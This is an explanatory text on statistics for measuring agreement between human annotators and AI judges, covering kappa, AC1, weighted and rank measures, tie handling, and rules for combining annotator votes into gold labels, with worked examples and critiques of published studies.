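Many papers translate coefficients into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary but thought the scale would be a useful guide.

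The verbal labels make it easy to overlook which coefficient a paper used. In the 100-response example, agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch designed it for kappa and AC1 is usually higher, but researchers still apply it to AC1. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that locate events in videos, had a second annotator repeat its quality checks. Raw agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.879, which the paper describes as substantial to near-perfect, citing Landis and Koch.

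Researchers also differ in how they use words such as "substantial". In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled AI descriptions of politically sensitive images. AC1 was 0.97 on whether the model had refused to answer, but only 0.39 on whether it had promoted the government's narrative. The paper includes the 0.39 among results it calls "still substantial", though it would be "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

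The scale also doesn't account for how the labels will be used. A kappa of 0.65 may be good enough to compare two chatbots over thousands of prompts, where errors can average out, but it would be worrying in a filter that decides whether each response is safe to show.

### Why 21 judges scored so much lower on kappa

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of raw agreement and kappa for AI judges. It covers 21 models from nine providers, tested in March and April 2026 on three sets of pairwise comparisons. MT-Bench has 2,391 human preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has 350 items in which one response is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Including additional tests of repeatability and position bias, the study produced about 541,000 verdicts.

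On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with raw agreement of 85%. The gap was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average disagreement | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 16.9 points | 38.6 points |
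| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

The judges' rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. A judge's kappa on one kind of comparison is therefore a poor predictor of its kappa on another.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement. Two raters who judge independently and split their verdicts evenly between A and B agree 50% of the time, but if they each choose A 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is only 33%. Norman and colleagues say the opposite when they explain the large MT-Bench gap. They describe A, B and "tie" as balanced there, and write that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

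The paper itself uses that one-third figure, but its reported kappas don't follow from it. Raw agreement of 85% with chance agreement of 33% gives a kappa of 0.78. The paper reports about 0.48, which would require chance agreement of about 71%.

When gold labels are split evenly between two options, chance agreement is 50% however the judge behaves. Kappa then equals 2 × raw agreement − 1, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the rate of disagreement. On the other two benchmarks, this formula predicts every judge's kappa to within 0.05 (RewardBench) and 0.09 (JudgeBench). The average gap between raw agreement and kappa is larger on JudgeBench mainly because the judges make more mistakes there.

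The appendix confirms that the RewardBench labels were balanced, although the paper's discussion section describes them as imbalanced. The benchmark's standard set-up always puts the preferred response first, so the gold label is always A. Kappa is then 0 for every judge, because observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. For a judge that picks A 95% of the time, both are 95%. The team avoided this by shuffling the responses, which balanced the labels and produced the smallest gaps in the study.

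The balanced-label rule is far off on MT-Bench, where it predicts a kappa of about 0.70 for a judge with 85% raw agreement. The most likely reason is that raw agreement and kappa were calculated on different items. The paper's raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but its appendix lists MT-Bench as a three-way choice between A, B and "tie", so kappa seems to include the ties.

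An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose people prefer A in 40 comparisons, prefer B in 40 and call 20 a tie. A judge that never answers "tie" matches people on 34 of the 40 comparisons in each of the first two groups and splits the ties evenly between A and B. Without the ties, raw agreement is 68 out of 80, or 85%, and kappa is 0.70. With them, raw agreement falls to 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47, close to the values in the study. The gap between 85% raw agreement without ties and a kappa of 0.47 with them is 38 points, of which about 17 come from adding the ties and 21 from correcting for chance.

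Zheng and colleagues' earlier MT-Bench results fit this explanation. With "equal" verdicts included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one-third.

The paper doesn't report the number of ties or the raw agreement with ties included, so this remains an inference. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check it. Their advice to publish kappa alongside raw agreement is still good, but both figures should cover the same items. Otherwise, readers will mistake the effect of the ties for chance agreement.

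## Measuring agreement on ratings

Ordinary kappa gives no credit for a near miss, such as a 6 against a 7. Most measures for ratings give some credit, but some of them compare the numbers themselves, while others compare only the order of the responses.

The table below shows invented scores for five responses on a 1–7 scale. The strict judge gives every response one point less than its gold score. The constant rater gives every response a 6 without reading it.

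| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Person | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strict judge | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Constant rater | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Which of the three looks best depends entirely on the measure.

| Measure | Question it answers | Person | Strict judge | Constant rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Same number? | 20% | 0% | 40% |
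| Within-one agreement | At most one point apart? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute difference | How far apart on average? | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Closer than chance? | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Interval alpha | Closer than chance, with any number of raters? | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variation comes from the responses? | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0 |
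| Pearson correlation | Do the scores lie on a straight line? | 0.64 | 1 | undefined |
| Spearman correlation | Same order? | 0.68 | 1 | undefined |
| Kendall's tau-b | Same order, pair by pair? | 0.59 | 1 | undefined |
| Standard deviation (gold: 0.75) | Same spread? | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0 |

### The constant-answer baseline

The constant rater has the highest exact agreement and the smallest mean absolute difference, yet its scores don't show which response is better. It does well because the gold scores are all close to 6. Real scores often bunch together too. For example, a rater that always answered 5 would have come within a point of most of the scores GPT-3.5-Turbo gave Alpaca's answers.

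Every distance measure therefore needs a constant-answer baseline, which is the result of giving all items the same score. The hardest constant to beat is the most common gold score for exact agreement and the median for mean absolute difference. A team can then report how much of the baseline's error a rater removes:

1 − (rater's mean absolute difference / constant's mean absolute difference)

For the person in the example, this is 1 − 0.8/0.6 = −0.33. The person predicts the gold score less accurately than a constant would, but their scores would still help someone choose the better of two responses.

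### Weighted kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation

Weighted kappa builds in a correction for chance. It gives each mismatch a penalty that grows with the distance between the scores:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weighted kappa uses the distance between two scores as the penalty, and quadratic weighted kappa uses the squared distance. The expected penalty is the average over every pairing of a score from one rater with a score from the other. For the person and the gold scores, the average squared difference is 0.8 for the actual pairs and 1.92 for all possible pairs, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.8/1.92 = 0.58. Linear kappa for the same scores is 0.29, so researchers should always report which weights they used.

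Krippendorff's alpha also has versions for ratings. Interval alpha uses the squared difference between two scores as their distance. Ordinal alpha bases distance on how many of the pooled scores fall between the two, which suits scales where the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 5 to 6.

The intraclass correlation splits the variation in scores into parts:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

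Item variance reflects real differences between responses, rater variance reflects differences in strictness, and residual variance is everything else. For the strict judge and the gold scores, the estimates are 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The "absolute agreement" version divides item variance by the total, which gives 0.7/1.2 = 0.58. The "consistency" version leaves rater variance out of the total, which gives 0.7/0.7 = 1.

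Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues used quadratic kappa in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026). Two people and GPT-4o rated 30 comments that surgeons had made to trainees, on six scales, each from 1 to 5. Kappa between the two people ranged from 0.44 for timeliness to 0.79 for encouragement. Kappa between GPT-4o and the people's average score ranged from 0.54 to 0.79, and was higher than kappa between the two people on four of the six scales.

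That doesn't show that GPT-4o was the better rater. An average of two people is less noisy than either person alone, so GPT-4o had an easier target than the people did. With only 30 comments, the confidence intervals are also wide. The human figure for encouragement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.91.

### When nearly every score is high

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) reported several agreement measures for the same ratings. Their AI system split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarised each one. Two tax-law experts then independently rated 28 issues from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, five of which appear below. AC2 is a weighted version of Gwet's AC1.

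| Quality | Exact agreement | Within one | AC2 | Quadratic kappa | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Legal language | 89.3% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Correctness of the summary | 85.7% | 96.4% | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 92.9% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 100% | 0.98 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

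Of the nine qualities, generality had the lowest exact agreement but the second-highest kappa. Form had a negative kappa even though the experts gave the same score to 22 of the 28 summaries and differed by at most one point on the rest.

The experts' average scores for form, 4.86 and 4.93, explain how this happened. The figures fit a pattern in which one expert gave four 4s, the other gave two, and both gave 5 to everything else. They never gave a 4 to the same summary. Someone who always answered 5 would have matched the first expert on 24 summaries and the second on 26, which is more often than the experts matched each other.

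Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2 here because of the kappa paradox. AC2 does reflect that both experts thought the summaries were well written. But the ratings contain no evidence that the experts could tell a better-written summary from a worse one, though six disagreements are too few to show that they couldn't. The ratings would therefore be a poor test of whether an AI judge can tell the difference.

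### Correlation, leniency and compressed scores

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two raters' average scores. For the person and the gold scores, r is 2.8/√(2.8 × 6.8) = 0.64. Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference, so the strict judge has a correlation of 1 despite never giving the right score. The constant rater's scores don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero.

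Spearman correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, and Kendall's tau counts how many pairs of items both raters put in the same order. Both are less sensitive to extreme scores than Pearson correlation. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added a single extreme point to a noisy set of invented scores. Pearson correlation became 0.99, while Kendall's tau was 0.82.

A correlation can't reveal whether a judge is lenient or uses too little of the scale, but the averages and standard deviations can. The mean squared difference between two raters splits exactly into three parts:

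(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − r)

In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations, calculated by dividing by the number of items. The first part measures leniency, the second measures spread, and the third measures how far the scores depart from a straight line. The strict judge's mean squared difference of 1 comes entirely from the first part. The person's 0.8 consists of 0 for leniency, 0.17 for spread and 0.63 for departure from a straight line.

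The two experts in the legal study also differed in leniency. One rated the generality of the issues 4.75 on average, and the other rated it 4.32. That gap helps explain why quadratic kappa (0.48) was lower than the correlation (0.63).

A judge with compressed scores might give 3, 4 and 5 to responses with gold scores of 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is still 1, but a filter that rejects responses scoring below 3 would let the worst one through.

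Rescaling each rater's scores can remove both problems. The usual method subtracts the rater's average from each score and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. This is reasonable when only relative quality matters and the raters scored the same items, or large random samples of them. If one rater was assigned better responses than another, rescaling would erase a real difference in quality.

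Rescaling a judge's scores before testing it is also a mistake if its raw scores will decide whether a response passes. A team that instead fits the rescaling on separate items and also uses it in the real system should test the rescaled scores.

Rescaling works badly when a rater's scores hardly vary. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes a set of translations that are all perfect except for one with a trivial error. Standardising the scores within that set makes that translation's score an extreme outlier.

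Rescaling also cannot fix a wrong order. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared automatic scores with human ones for more than a decade. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest full results. One team converted the scores of an existing system, COMET-22, into ranks within each language pair. Accuracy at ordering translations of the same passage stayed at 0.539.

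### How tied scores distort Kendall's tau

Whole-number scores produce many ties, and versions of Kendall's tau handle them differently. Let C be the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ count the pairs that only the first or only the second rater scored equally. The common version, tau-b, is:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

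Pairs that both raters tied don't appear anywhere in this formula, so a judge gets no direct credit for recognising that two responses are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues proposed tie-aware pairwise accuracy, which does give credit:

accuracy = (C + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

They illustrate the difference between tau-b and tie-aware accuracy with gold scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong on one of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong on the six pairs that should be tied. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, but tie-aware accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

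The choice of measure strongly affected real rankings. Deutsch and colleagues compared 18 automatic scorers of English–German translations. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, came first on tau-b, sixth on tie-aware accuracy, and 15th on an older version of tau that counts a scorer's ties as errors.

Ties can also inflate a scorer's average tau-b. If a scorer gives every translation of a passage the same score, tau-b is undefined for that passage, and researchers usually drop it from the average. This left 773 passages for the scorer MaTESe and 1,133 for Metric-X. MaTESe had the higher average, 0.281 against 0.270, but Metric-X averaged 0.296 on the same 773 passages.

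Tie-aware accuracy puts scorers that use long decimals at a disadvantage because they almost never produce a tie. Deutsch and colleagues added "tie calibration", which treats scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold. They choose the threshold that gives each scorer its highest accuracy on the test data. This helps compare scorers, but it makes each one look somewhat better than it would on new data. For Chinese–English, the best threshold from one year's data worked poorly on the next year's, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

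The constant-answer baseline is essential here as well. On the English–German data, a scorer that called every pair a tie reached 0.534, because about 53% of the pairs were ties in the human ratings. The best scorer reached only 0.605.

WMT used the measure for single translations in 2025, and *PEAR* (2026), which introduces a newer translation scorer, also reports it. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* uses tau-b instead. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites evidence that tie calibration is unreliable.

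Dilanni and Deutsch object that tie-aware accuracy ignores the size of score differences, so a small ranking error counts as much as a large one. When they treated two further rounds of human ratings as if they came from automatic scorers, tie-aware accuracy ranked them only fifth and eighth on English–German. Their alternative, a Pearson correlation on the score differences between translations of the same passage, ranked the human ratings first and second, but a single extreme score can distort it.

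### Single items and whole systems

Researchers often want to know which system is better overall, so they compare the systems' average scores. Averaging cancels much of a judge's random error, so a judge can rank systems well even when its scores for single responses are unreliable.

In the 2025 WMT results, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 for comparing translation systems, the highest of any scorer, but only 0.489 for comparing single translations. Claude 4 scored 0.833 and 0.352. The much simpler chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human one, scored 0.789 and 0.554.

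Claude 4's 0.352 is lower than random scores would get. A scorer that used only the source text, and so gave all translations of a passage the same score, reached 0.193, which should equal the average share of pairs that people tied. Random scores without ties would correctly order half of the pairs that people didn't tie, and so reach about 0.40. Claude 4 probably fell below that because it gave many translations the same score, and tie calibration can add ties but can't break them. Lavie and colleagues call the weak results for single translations surprising and say the results need more analysis.

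The two kinds of score also need different measures. A few very bad systems can produce a high correlation between system averages even if the judge can't separate the good ones. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes how translation researchers moved to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do. WMT now uses a softer version based on statistical significance:

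soft pairwise accuracy = average of 1 − |p(human) − p(judge)| over all pairs of systems

Each p-value measures how easily chance could explain one system's lead over the other. If people slightly favour system A (p = 0.45) and the judge slightly favours B (p = 0.55 for the same test), ordinary pairwise accuracy counts this as a complete error. Soft pairwise accuracy gives 0.90, because neither result is strong evidence of a difference.

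For single items, agreement also depends on which items are compared. Pooling responses to all prompts raises a judge's correlation with human scores if its scores track how hard the prompts are. In Dilanni and Deutsch's English–German data, a scorer that saw only the source text had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.262 with human scores. BLEU, a long-established measure that compares translations with a human one, had 0.149. Calculating correlations separately for each passage and averaging them lowered the source-only scorer to 0 and raised BLEU to 0.196.

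Two sets of scores can correlate much more strongly when averaged than on single items. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave 14 models two kinds of test on the same scientific problems. One measured how well a model's formula predicted real data, and the other whether the model could recover a hidden formula. The models' average scores on the two tests correlated at 0.83, but across individual problems GPT-6's scores correlated at only 0.06.

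A judge used to rank systems on a leaderboard should be tested at the system level, ideally on systems of similar quality. One that chooses between responses or supplies training rewards needs to be tested on responses to the same prompt. WMT (2026) still evaluates automatic scores at both levels.

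## Turning several votes or scores into one gold label

Suppose three annotators score the same response 2, 6 and 7 on a 1–7 scale. The gold label depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | Gold label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | None, because all three scores differ |
| Mean | 5 |
| Median | 6 |
| Mean after dropping the outlying score | 6.5 |
| Unanimous items only | None, and the response leaves the data set |
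| Senior annotator decides | Depends on why one annotator gave a 2 |
| Weighted mean, first annotator counting double | 4.25 |

An AI judge that gave this response a 6 would match the gold label exactly if the label were the median, but would be off by 1.75 points if it were the weighted mean. Each rule rests on a different assumption about why people disagree, so none is best for every task.

### Majority vote

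Majority vote is the simplest rule and the most common one for pairwise rankings. It works when annotators are right more often than not and make mistakes independently. Votes with no winner need a separate tie-breaking rule.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and each of three annotators picks the correct one 70% of the time. The majority is correct if all three are (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78.4%. With five such annotators, the majority is correct 83.7% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each annotator is correct less than half the time. If each is correct 40% of the time, a majority of three is correct 35.2% of the time.

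A more accurate gold label also raises the AI judge's score. The table below assumes a judge that is correct on 90% of items and whose mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'.

| Annotators | Gold label correct | Judge's agreement with it | Gold label correct if 20% of items mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.0% | 78.7% |

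The judge's agreement rises by 11 percentage points although the judge itself does not change. Even a perfect judge would score only 78.4% against the majority vote of three annotators.

The last column shows the effect of shared mistakes. On 20% of items, something such as a confident false claim misleads every annotator. Each annotator is correct on 87.5% of the rest, so each is still correct on 70% of items overall. Adding annotators cannot raise this gold label's accuracy above 80%. If annotators always made the same mistakes, adding more would not improve the label at all. A judge misled in the same way would also be marked correct on those items.

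A panel of AI models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven language models label texts and took the most common answer as each text's label. They recommend choosing models from different developers, because similar models tend to make the same errors.

With three or more options, people often say "majority" when they mean plurality, the label with the most votes even if that is not more than half. Votes of A, A, B and "equal" give A a plurality but not a majority. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that voting theory offers many other rules, and that the best one for recovering a true answer depends on how the annotators err.

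### Means and medians

The mean uses every score and is best when annotators use the scale in the same way and are as likely to score too high as too low, because their errors then tend to cancel out. For k annotators whose individual scores have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), as it does for an AI judge's repeated runs. If r is 0.4, the average of three annotators has a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and the average of five has 2/2.6 = 0.77. Reaching 0.90 would take 14 annotators.

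In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) object that researchers often use averaged labels but report the reliability of single annotators, which makes the labels look less reliable than they are. They collected the ratings for WordSim-353, a benchmark in which people rate how similar two words are in meaning, again twice, with 13 ratings per word pair each time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The Spearman–Brown formula closely predicted this increase from only two ratings per pair. They recommend reporting both figures, the first to describe the labelling process and the second to describe the finished labels.

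They knew of no equivalent of the Spearman–Brown formula for majority votes. A team can instead collect two independent sets of votes, take the majority in each, and calculate kappa between the two sets of gold labels. For annotators who are correct 70% of the time on two equally common labels, kappa is 0.16 between individuals and 0.32 between majorities of three. Spearman–Brown would have predicted 0.36 for the majorities.

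The mean and median differ most when one score is far from the rest, as with 2, 6 and 7. If the 2 came from someone who read the scale backwards, the median of 6 is the better label, because it would be 6 whether the lowest score was 1 or 5. But if that annotator was the only one to notice an invented fact, the mean of 5 at least reflects the problem, which the median doesn't. The median is therefore safer when annotators are careless, but the mean is better when they are careful and notice different things.

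Many teams round the mean to keep the gold label on the same scale as the judge's scores. The mean of three whole numbers always ends in .00, .33 or .67, so rounding it is never ambiguous. With two or four annotators, the mean can end in .5, and the team needs a rule for rounding halves. Python's built-in `round` function rounds them to the nearest even number, so 5.5 becomes 6 but 4.5 becomes 4. Always rounding halves up raises the average gold score, which makes the judge look stricter than it is. If half of all items have a mean ending in .5, the average rises by 0.25.

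Rounding also exaggerates small differences. The mean of 5, 5 and 6 rounds to 5, while the mean of 5, 6 and 6 rounds to 6. Rounding is necessary for measuring exact agreement, but a team that reports correlations or average differences can use the unrounded mean.

Bansal and colleagues used the rounded mean of three human scores as the gold label for 1,000 responses. On average, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores differed from the gold label by 0.9 points and held-out human scores by 1.08. Averaging may explain part of the AI's advantage, because a mean varies less than individual scores. With a single-annotator reliability of 0.4, the mean of three scores has a standard deviation 23% lower than a single score's. This smaller spread favors a rater who stays near the middle of the gold scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave mostly 5s and 6s, while people often gave a 7.

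### Dropping outlying scores

Some teams discard the scores furthest from the rest before averaging, on the assumption that an unusual score is a mistake. NVIDIA does this for its HelpSteer data sets, which it built to train reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five votes on each comparison. Annotators chose a score from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no 0, or marked neither response as valid. The team then applied these rules:

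1. Remove the comparison if any annotator chose "neither response is valid".
2. Keep the three scores that are closest together.
3. Remove the comparison if those three scores span more than two points.
4. Average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Leave comparisons with a rounded average of 0 out of reward-model training.

The resulting 40,476 comparisons had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.890, which the team attributes to strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering. In the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* data set (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), filtering raised kappa from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after steps 2 and 3, and to 0.878 after removing the zeros.

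Random votes would do almost as well. If three annotators each picked one of the six scores at random, 60 of the 216 combinations would span two points or less. In those 60, the squared difference between two annotators' scores averages 1.47, compared with 8.6 expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 1.47/8.6 = 0.83. Removing the zeros raises kappa to 0.86.

The real annotators clearly weren't guessing. Their raw kappa was well above zero, and step 3 removed only 10% of their comparisons, whereas it would have removed 72% if they had voted at random. But the kappa after filtering is hardly evidence of their reliability, because it would have been high even with random votes. A team that filters its votes should report the agreement measured before filtering.

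Adding annotators also weakens this filter. With five scores, at least three must favour the same response, and three scores on the same side are never more than two points apart, so every comparison with five scores passes step 3. For example, scores of −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3 are reduced to 1, 2 and 3, and the gold label is a clear preference for response 2, even though two of the five annotators preferred response 1. With scores of −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to 0, whereas a majority vote would have picked response 1.

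Better instructions can improve agreement without discarding any annotations. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) clarified the guidelines while collecting the original *HelpSteer2* ratings, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the guidelines, because the team and its contractor also filtered out about half of all annotations.

### Keeping only unanimous items

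A stricter rule keeps an item only if every annotator gave it the same label. This suits a benchmark that needs clear right answers. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants ignore a user's stored preferences when they don't fit the situation, such as a preference for emojis in a message to a tax official. Three annotators decided which preferences suited which situations. They were unanimous on 94.3% of cases, and the team removed the other 5.7% as mostly borderline. The team had already cut 10 of 49 situations to avoid those where people's judgments might vary, so the full selection was stricter than the 5.7% suggests.

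Keeping only unanimous items makes almost any judge look better, partly because the labels are more accurate. In the example with the three annotators who are each correct 70% of the time and the judge that is correct 90% of the time, the annotators all agree on 37% of items, and their shared label is correct on 93% of those. The judge's agreement with the label is 72.7% when the label is a majority vote on all items and 84.2% when only unanimous items are kept. Every item in this example is equally hard, so the increase comes from more accurate labels and not from easier items.

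Items that divide people also tend to be harder for AI judges. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a data set with four human votes on each comparison. In about 39% of comparisons, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. A unanimity rule would remove all of these, along with milder disagreements. If a judge matched the gold label on 90% of the remaining items and 60% of the removed ones, removing 39% of the items would raise its agreement from 78% to 90%.

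A small sample may not show this effect. In the ten invented comparisons, H1, H2 and H3 reached a majority on nine items, three of them unanimously. Keeping only those three would raise H4's agreement with the majority label from 5 out of 9 to 3 out of 3, but lower the judge's from 7 out of 9 to 2 out of 3.

Unanimous items are still useful for finding a judge's clearest mistakes. But the main score should cover all items, alongside separate scores for unanimous and split items and the percentage of items in each group.

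### Strict consensus and adjudication

When annotators look for errors, a team can count an error only if all of them flag it. This strict consensus rule suits tasks where false alarms are a bigger problem than missed errors. Suppose an expert catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Two such experts working independently would both flag 64% of the real errors and only 0.25% of the sound items. If one flag were enough, they would catch 96% of the errors but wrongly flag almost 10% of the sound items.

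Strict consensus can therefore penalise a judge for finding real errors. A perfect judge would find all 100 errors in a set, but the gold labels would include only about 64 of them, so the other 36 would count as false alarms. In safety screening, where a missed violation can do serious harm, it is usually better to take a second look at anything that even one annotator flags.

Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) used strict consensus in *Tiny Moves* to check an AI judge on 20 descriptions of biological processes. They had planted errors in the descriptions, and an AI system had tried to repair them. Two experts and the judge then each decided whether an error remained. Alpha was 0.90 between the experts, 1.00 between the judge and the second expert, and 0.90 between the judge and the consensus. These figures fit a single disagreement, in which the second expert and the judge flagged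 an error and the first expert didn't. Strict consensus required both experts to flag an error, so the judge's flag counted as a mistake, whereas the judge's alpha would have been 1.00 if one expert's flag had been enough.

Adjudication brings in another person, often a senior annotator, to settle disagreements. It is best when there is a correct answer that takes expertise to find. Suppose two annotators are each correct 70% of the time and an adjudicator is correct 90% of the time. Both annotators are correct on 49% of items and they split on 42%, so the gold label is correct on 49% + (0.9 × 42%) = 86.8% of items. Even a perfect adjudicator couldn't exceed 91%, because both annotators are wrong on the other 9% and nobody reviews those. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of the items the annotators agreed on would help reveal these errors.

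If the third person is no better than the first two, accuracy is the same 78.4% as with a three-person majority. But only 42% of items need a third vote, so the average is 2.42 votes per item instead of three.

The adjudicator shouldn't see the AI judge's verdict, for the same reason that annotators shouldn't. On questions of taste, the main risk is that one person's preferences decide every contested item.

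Agreement also needs to be measured before adjudication, because adjudication leaves only one label per item. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, pairs of annotators coded each paper and a third reviewer settled disagreements. Before adjudication, the pairs agreed on the main category 89.83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Fifteen text fields had a kappa of 1.00, but according to the survey, this reflects agreed wording and isn't an independent measure of reliability.

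### Weighting annotators by accuracy

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much influence as an excellent one. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy from the votes alone and weights the votes accordingly. It works in a loop:

1. Start with the vote shares. An item with two votes for A and one for B is provisionally 67% likely to be A.
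2. Estimate how common each label is and how each annotator errs. For example, estimate how often H1 answers A, B or "equal" when the correct label is probably A.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing, then take the most probable label.

The calculation in step 3 is:

P(label | votes) ∝ P(label) × P(first vote | label) × P(second vote | label) × …

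The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all labels need scaling to add up to 1. Suppose A and B are equally common, one annotator is correct 90% of the time, and two others are each correct 60% of the time. The first votes A and the others vote B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1, so A is 80% likely despite losing the vote. A simple majority of these three annotators would be correct 79.2% of the time, less often than the first annotator alone.

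Dawid and Skene's model is most useful when annotators vary widely in accuracy and each has labelled many items. It assumes that every item has one correct label, that each annotator's error rates stay the same from item to item, and that annotators make mistakes independently. When annotators share mistakes, the model becomes badly overconfident. Suppose five nearly identical AI judges, each correct 70% of the time, all vote for A. Even if the model were given their true accuracy, it would calculate odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and so assign a 98.6% probability to a label that is correct only 70% of the time.

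De-Marcos and colleagues chose simple majority voting to combine the votes of their eleven models. They cite studies in which majority voting beat Dawid and Skene's model with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, because the more complex model can fit noise in the votes.

They also estimate each model's skill from how often it matches the majority, and argue that this avoids circularity because the majority comes from all the models. But each model's own vote counts towards that majority. With three independent annotators who are each correct 70% of the time, each would match the majority on 79% of items, while an equally accurate annotator whose vote wasn't counted would match it on 61%. With eleven models, the advantage is smaller but still present.

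Weighting can also discount a legitimate minority view. In the ten invented comparisons, the model would probably rate H3, who was outvoted in every two-to-one split, as the least accurate of the first three annotators, even if H3 was only applying a different standard. Test items with known answers could help, but only for questions that have a correct answer.

### More annotators or more items?

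With a fixed budget, each extra vote on an item means one less vote for a new item. If the aim is to find the better of two judges, labeling new items usually helps more than adding votes to the same items. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for classifiers that choose between two labels, one label on each of many items identifies the better classifier more reliably than majority votes on fewer items.

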